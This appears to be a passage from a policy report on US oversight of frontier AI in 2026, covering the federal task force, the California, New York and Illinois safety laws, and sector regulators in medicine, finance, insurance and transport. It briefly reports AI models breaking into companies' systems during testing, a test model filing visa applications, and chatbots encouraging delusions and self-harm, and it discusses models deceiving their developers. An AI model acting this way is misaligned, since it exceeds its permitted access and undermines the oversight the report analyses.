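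The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes two results. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". It also assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

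No one at the meeting discussed new laws or rules, but the four leaders told companies they would not tolerate late warnings, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". This suggests that officials do not think companies have been telling them enough, though without a legal duty to notify, it is hard to say when a notification is late. The leaders' first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In early November, the White House could still cite only the task force's creation and the report it had commissioned.

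### How the arrangement differs from the revoked duty

| | Federal duty, 2023 to January 2025 | Federal arrangement, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must take part** | Companies training or planning models above a compute threshold, and owners of very large clusters | Nobody; developers choose whether to submit a model |
| **Which risks officials examine** | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication and the theft of weights | Cyber capability under the order; CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons |
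| **Who sees the results** | The Commerce Department, in confidence | The NSA, other agencies and the developer; CAISI has paused its public reports |
| **What happens on refusal** | A fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison under the Defense Production Act | No stated penalty, but Commerce has used export controls against one developer |

Neither system gave the public any test results. Secrecy has nonetheless grown, because in 2024 anyone could read and comment on the questions BIS proposed to ask. The largest loss is that the June order covers a narrower range of risks. It does not cover a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself to other machines if that model has no unusual skill at hacking. CAISI might find such a problem under its own agreements, if it has enough staff to look.

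The penalties have also changed in kind. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large developer, though the threat of prison for an executive is serious. Losing a flagship product for 19 days costs far more than the fine, and a company cannot know in advance what would cause it.

### Do volunteers give better information?

The best argument for voluntary access is that a cooperative developer can offer things no official would think to demand. Its engineers can explain odd results, remove safeguards so that testers see what the model can do without them, and supply a version that is still in development. Compelled answers tend to go through lawyers, who answer the question as written. Voluntary agreements are also quicker to change than regulations.

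This works only while developers believe that what they disclose will not be used against them. The Atlantic Council's analysis warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can trigger enforcement, and the Fable 5 episode has given them reason to worry. The analysis proposes keeping CAISI in charge of evaluation and letting BIS restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The thresholds for review would not depend on what companies had volunteered. These rules are sensible, but CAISI would need to be larger to carry them out.

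The argument against relying on volunteers is that a developer with something to hide, or a launch date to meet, can decline to take part, or can submit one model and keep another for its own use. Even a willing developer may involve the government too late. Forlini reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, and a review timed to a model's release does not address harm that occurs while the developer is still testing it.

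Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued after these incidents that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious cases and more insight into internal deployment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes the June order, arguing that the public should not have to trust institutions' claims about AI when verifiable evidence is possible.

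Both sides are persuasive because they are thinking of different information. Testers need the developer's help to learn what a new model can do, and compulsion adds little. But a developer already knows about an incident and may prefer not to share it, so a legal duty to report has a clear advantage there. Voluntary testing and mandatory reporting could operate side by side, provided that a company would not lose its product merely for reporting promptly and honestly. The federal government now has the testing agreements and a promise to build a reporting system, but it does not require developers to report incidents.

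## What must frontier developers report to California, New York and Illinois?

California requires frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model and to report certain accidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a safety plan and send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models they use internally. New York will require much the same from January 1, 2027. Illinois will phase in its requirements during 2027 and 2028 and add a yearly independent audit. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market. A leading developer can therefore hardly avoid these laws by doing business elsewhere.

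### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, based its principles on "trust but verify". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

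Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow the group's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

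SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its provision for damages. It allows penalties for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the developer's own plan, but not for a catastrophe itself. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker bill to lobbying by the technology industry. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quotes even Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". His objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because the new law still selects models by training compute.

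### Which companies and models SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are included so that a rich parent company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

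SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about its new frontier models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and report on internal deployment. The law's penalties also cover only large developers, so a smaller company that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

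The compute test applies to each model as well as to the company. If a developer that has trained one frontier model releases another trained with too little compute to meet the test, SB 53 does not require a report on the second model and only encourages the developer to report accidents involving it. This exemption covers most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change them. Among other things, the department must consider whether people outside a company can check if it is covered. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take another law.

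Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

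### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies if so, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment.

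Developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Two companies could set very different thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge and both comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

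A developer's voluntary commitments in its framework are legally binding. If a developer writes that outside experts will test every model before release and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may change its framework at any time, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. Customers could therefore be using a new model for weeks before anyone outside the company learned that it had relaxed the relevant safeguard.

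The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only list the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in the "system card", the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

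Developers can redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

### What developers must tell the state in confidence

The transparency report covers only models that a developer makes available to others. A developer may use a more capable model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help train the next model. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule.

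A developer that has done no assessment has nothing to summarize, just as a developer that had done no red-team testing had no results to give the federal government in 2024. But California makes the assessment harder to skip, because a developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages internal risks, and the developer must follow that framework.

All frontier developers, large and small, must report a critical safety incident, which the law defines as any of four events:

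- **Tampering with or theft of weights:** unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

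If a spy stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fall into the first category. Deception is the only event that a developer must report before harm occurs, and a company might reasonably argue that a single lie by a model did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (September 2026) that the law had not covered that summer's break-in by OpenAI's models.

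The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report need only include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review these reports.

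### Protection for whistleblowers

Officials will often depend on employees to tell them when a developer has left something out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. In court, the employee has to show that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

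The whistleblower section is broader than the rest of the law because it refers to "foundation models" with no compute threshold. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can therefore also warn about a smaller model.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer on another team who reports a violation, but SB 53 does not protect that engineer for warning about a danger that breaks no law. The word "employee" also appears to exclude independent contractors, including some outside testers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

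### Penalties and the federal alternative

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a court may have to decide whether a developer that ignored its framework for six months committed one violation or many.

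SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and would violate SB 53 if it failed to do so. Because this option covers only incident reports, SB 53 would still require the developer's framework, model reports and internal-deployment summaries.

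Such a standard would not necessarily require an act of Congress, because a guidance document can qualify. The warning system that the Super Intelligence Force has ordered might qualify if officials published standards for it that were as strict as California's.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a different kind of bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She and the legislature had already agreed on amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced most of the original text with California's.

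The replacement also changed who administers the law. In the original version, the attorney general could read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Developers will now report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

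The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. The two states' framework requirements differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A vague framework that satisfied California might therefore not satisfy New York.

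Developers must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register. From January 1, 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and the company must renew it every two years. The Act does not require DIGIT to judge whether a model is safe before the company can proceed. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, in addition to other penalties. Registered developers share the cost of running DIGIT, which must publish a list of them.

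A large developer that breaks the main duties can owe up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general sues for these penalties, and the Act gives private individuals no right to do so.

DIGIT's most important power may be its authority to write rules. It can consider requiring developers to report more, including by sending follow-up information after an incident and submitting their safety frameworks directly. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. Hochul has suggested that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act mentions only reporting and publication as possible additions, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need a new law.

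### The Illinois law and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It uses the same definitions and the same ten framework subjects as the first two. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. From January 1, 2027, they must also register and renew their registration every year.

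The framework duty and the audits begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Each large developer must hire a competent outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

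The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and report whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, model reports and internal-deployment summaries. The auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised, but doesn't have to determine whether the test was good or whether the model is safe. The duty to report incidents is in another section of the Act, so the auditor would examine it only through what the framework says about handling incidents.

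Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, and the developer can still legally withhold protected material if they ask for access. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, will be the only outsider to have seen the evidence on some questions.

### How the three laws differ in practice

| | **California SB 53** | **New York RAISE Act** | **Illinois Act** |
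|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| **Published framework** | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| **Report with each new model** | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
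| **Internal-deployment summaries** | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Registration** | No | Every two years | Every year |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
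| **Whistleblower section** | Yes, for risk staff | No | Yes, for risk staff; general law covers others |
| **Maximum penalty for large developers** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Federal alternative** | Incident reports only | Incident reports only, with copies to the state | Whole Act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

Levi and colleagues say the Illinois law adds to a "patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a model that the three states share, which is closer to the text of the laws for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts built around published safety frameworks.

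Because all three laws define an incident the same way, the shortest deadline will in effect become the national one. A company that has to inform New York and Illinois within three days gains little by waiting another twelve to inform California. It may have to report before it understands what happened, but all three laws let it amend the report later.

A company that already complies with California's law can reuse its framework and model reports. It must also register in two states, pay a share of their costs and, from 2028, prepare for the Illinois audit. The audit will probably affect other states too, because most developers have one framework for the whole company. If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer broke its framework, the auditor will publish evidence that California's attorney general can use.

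Illinois also protects more whistleblowers. Its general Whistleblower Act already covers any employee who warns a government agency of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Lawmakers added explicit protection for employees who report violations of the AI law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

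California and New York would let a future federal standard replace only their incident reports, and New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would let a developer satisfy its whole Act by following a federal standard that required equivalent incident reports and audits. If the standard didn't require audits, the whole Illinois Act would still apply.

### Enforcement so far

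The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The group could make this argument because developers have to publish their commitments, which lets outsiders compare them with what the developers do.

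Attorney General Rob Bonta's best-known step is his formal investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. He announced it in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can obtain internal documents that a developer would never put in an SB 53 report. If Pho is right that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, Bonta may have to rely on other California laws. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he and a state senator also want stricter rules.

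Neither case is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. Attorneys general do not announce every inquiry, so there may be other cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation blames the law's design, which has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That criticism is fair, and the Illinois audits partly address it.

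New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce until 2027. DIGIT, the New York office that will soon have to read technical assessments from highly sophisticated companies, got a late start. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026. It opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act.

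### How state reports compare with the federal reports of 2024

The states collect information that the federal government did not request in 2024. The federal survey covered tests, training and security but created no continuing duty to report accidents. California receives incident reports and regular summaries of internal risk, and it can hold a company to its published framework. The state duties are also set by statute, so a new governor cannot cancel them on taking office.

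The federal government got earlier notice, however, because companies also had to report planned training runs and large computing clusters. None of the three state laws requires them to report either one. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run above 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell California that the run has begun. New York and Illinois will learn from registration who the large developers are, but not what they are training.

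The state laws also require less detail about tests and security. Commerce could demand the results of red-team tests and a description of how a company protected its weights, while the states mostly receive summaries and redacted documents. The state laws would not cover a specialized biology model trained with 10^23 operations, which the federal duty covered, because they apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26.

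Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that state law requires, whereas Commerce kept companies' answers confidential. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats this evidence as the law's main purpose, since it can inform later rules. The report adds that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

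The public cannot request the incident reports or internal-deployment summaries under California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Starting on January 1, 2027, it will give the legislature and the governor a yearly overview of incidents that omits company names. New York's first overview is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description could identify the company, so these overviews may contain little detail.

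Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government, which could then learn again about some dangers that developers now disclose to it only voluntarily. New York's sharing clause allows DIGIT to send both incident reports and internal-deployment summaries to "other governmental entities", while the California and Illinois clauses do not mention the summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that financial regulators already share to send such reports securely to other states, including those with no frontier AI law.

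## Who oversees AI once it is used in medicine, finance, transport and consumer products?

The regulators that oversaw these fields before AI now oversee most of the AI used in them. The FDA reviews an AI tool that reads brain scans because the tool is a medical device. An insurance commissioner can question an insurer about its software because the state licenses the insurer. A state attorney general can sue when a product has hurt or misled people. These officials have stronger powers and longer experience than the new state offices that read frontier developers' reports, but they usually know little about the general-purpose model inside a product.

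### How existing powers reach AI

Sector regulators have authority over products, licenses or firms. The FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulate products, so they can act against a dangerous product regardless of the technology in it. States license doctors and insurers, who keep all their professional duties when they delegate part of their work to software. Bank examiners supervise the whole bank and can ask how it makes any important decision, including decisions it makes with software it bought.

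Regulators' authority over AI depends on the product, license or firm involved, so the same language model may be regulated in one product and unregulated in another. A company that sells the model to detect strokes needs permission from the FDA, but a hospital that uses it to draft appointment letters does not. Most states also regulate AI field by field, although Colorado has passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that covers several fields.

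### Medicine: the FDA's line between devices and advice

Federal law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Most makers of AI devices get the FDA's permission to sell them by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence and full approval. After the sale, makers must report deaths and serious injuries. They can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future software changes, so that they don't have to apply again for each one.

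In 2016, Congress took some "clinical decision support" software out of this system through section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Covington, 2026). The exclusion broadly covers software that advises a health professional, does not analyze medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice. A language model fits the last condition poorly because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

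On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which medical software counts as a device. It had treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. It will now ease enforcement for some of these products, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software that day. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the changes as more deregulatory, while Covington thinks they are not a fundamental shift because many of the old policies remain.

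Covington is right about the law, since guidance cannot change a statute. But for a software company, a promise not to enforce a rule is almost as good as an exemption until another commissioner withdraws it. The FDA also made the change without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for revisions of this size. It adds that neither document issued that day specifically mentions AI, even though the commissioner presented them as promoting AI innovation.

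On August 18, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterward (FDA (2026)). The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that explains a diagnosis to a patient would score lower on independence than one that can order a test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea but calls for refinements, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The discussion paper is not binding, so the ordinary device rules still apply.

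### Utah's prescribing pilots

The FDA regulates medical products, but the states decide who may practice medicine and prescribe drugs. An AI program that prescribes drugs therefore concerns both. Utah has gone furthest in letting companies try such programs.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to relax a state rule for one company and one product, but the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, an agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, for 12 months each time, and the office can end it at any time.

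The first medical pilots allowed AI only to renew prescriptions a doctor had already written. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Nolla says no other state regulator has authorized this. The app is open only to adults, who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and it produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It may prescribe only certain creams and gels. Fixed rules, which the office calls "hard stops", make it block or hand over cases outside its limits, such as severe acne or a patient who is pregnant.

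Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages of review:

1. **The first 100 patients:** two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. **Up to 500 patients:** the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
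3. **Later patients:** a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the app passed to a human.

To move up a stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement between the app and the physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state. The Utah office adds that the app must not have missed any hard stops.

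These targets are sensible, but the samples are small. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without serious harm, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be far too weak a test for a blood thinner. The 95% agreement target also counts all disagreements equally, whether the physician would have chosen a slightly different cream or sent the patient to a specialist. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that more than 10,000 cases were tested before the launch, but that evidence comes from the company itself.

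Utah's rules for incidents are stricter than those for frontier developers. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws do not automatically suspend anything after an incident. Every prescription in Utah's program has a licensed physician's name on it, Nolla must have insurance or its own funds to cover claims, and injured patients can still sue for malpractice.

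Utah's medical board thought an earlier pilot went too fast. The state announced in January 2026 that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards in its reply but said it looked forward to involving the board more. A working group from the board now meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals.

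The office has also tightened Doctronic's agreement. Doctronic could originally have moved to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so it might have qualified by renewing common blood-pressure pills and then renewed other drugs for which physicians had checked few prescriptions. It now needs 250 in each group of medications. Early results suggested that the system generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

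Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that researchers are asking whether an AI prescription system also needs the FDA's permission. Utah cannot settle that question, and its AI office accepts that its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. The argument for FDA review becomes stronger at each stage of a pilot, because the exclusion for decision-support software assumes that the software is advising a professional. That assumption is hard to maintain once the app sends a prescription without a physician's prior approval.

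### Banks and securities firms

Federal bank examiners oversee AI as part of checking that banks manage their risks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, SR 11-7, on the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test each one, and check whether it still worked as conditions changed. The guidance defined a model broadly enough to cover machine learning.

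Regulators have since loosened these expectations. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that it did not require annual model validation. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that does not cover generative AI. A bank remains responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but examiners have less detailed guidance for judging the bank's controls.

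The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has relied mostly on fraud law. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. According to the SEC, he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were doing much of the work by hand. This kind of case protects investors from false claims about AI, but it does little about AI that works as advertised and steers people toward bad investments. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on that problem that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate certain conflicts of interest in their predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

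### Insurance

Congress left insurance largely to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. State commissioners license insurers, inspect their records and can punish unfair practices. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes texts for states to adopt but cannot make law itself.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and roughly half the states have issued a version of it. It states that existing laws against unfair discrimination and unfair claims handling apply to decisions made with AI. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written program for managing its AI, with senior managers responsible for it, and be ready to show the state's commissioner how it tests for errors and bias. Insurers should also check the software they buy and, where appropriate, negotiate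 contracts that let them audit the seller.

In 2026 a group of states began testing a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI systems. This should make the bulletin more useful, because a small insurance department might not know what to ask. California has a firmer rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, its law has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so an insurer cannot let an algorithm alone refuse treatment as unnecessary. A regulator can enforce this by checking who made the decision, without knowing how the algorithm works.

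### Automated vehicles

Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the cars before they go on sale. The agency can investigate defects and order recalls. Most of the standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and they do not test whether a computer drives well.

NHTSA therefore depends heavily on crash reports. An order it first issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. This reporting duty differs from the lapsed one for frontier models in that a crash triggers it and NHTSA publishes much of the data. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones.

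States decide who may drive on their roads, and several have extended that power to cars without drivers. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless cars, and from another state agency to carry paying passengers. The department can suspend the permits it issues if a vehicle is unsafe. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

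A case involving school buses shows how federal and local officials can work together. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, the driverless taxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then supplied records of repeated violations there. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. Nobody had tested for this fault thoroughly enough before the cars were on public roads, but local officials noticed it and NHTSA had the power to act on their evidence.

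### Attorneys general and consumer-protection law

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can use in almost any industry. To show deception, the state compares what a company told its customers with what it sold them. It does not have to prove that the company trained its model carelessly, which would be much harder for an outsider.

Texas used this approach in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' records. The company advertised that the software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 cases, and the attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but settled, promising to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about the product's risks.

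The claims against OpenAI are much larger. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

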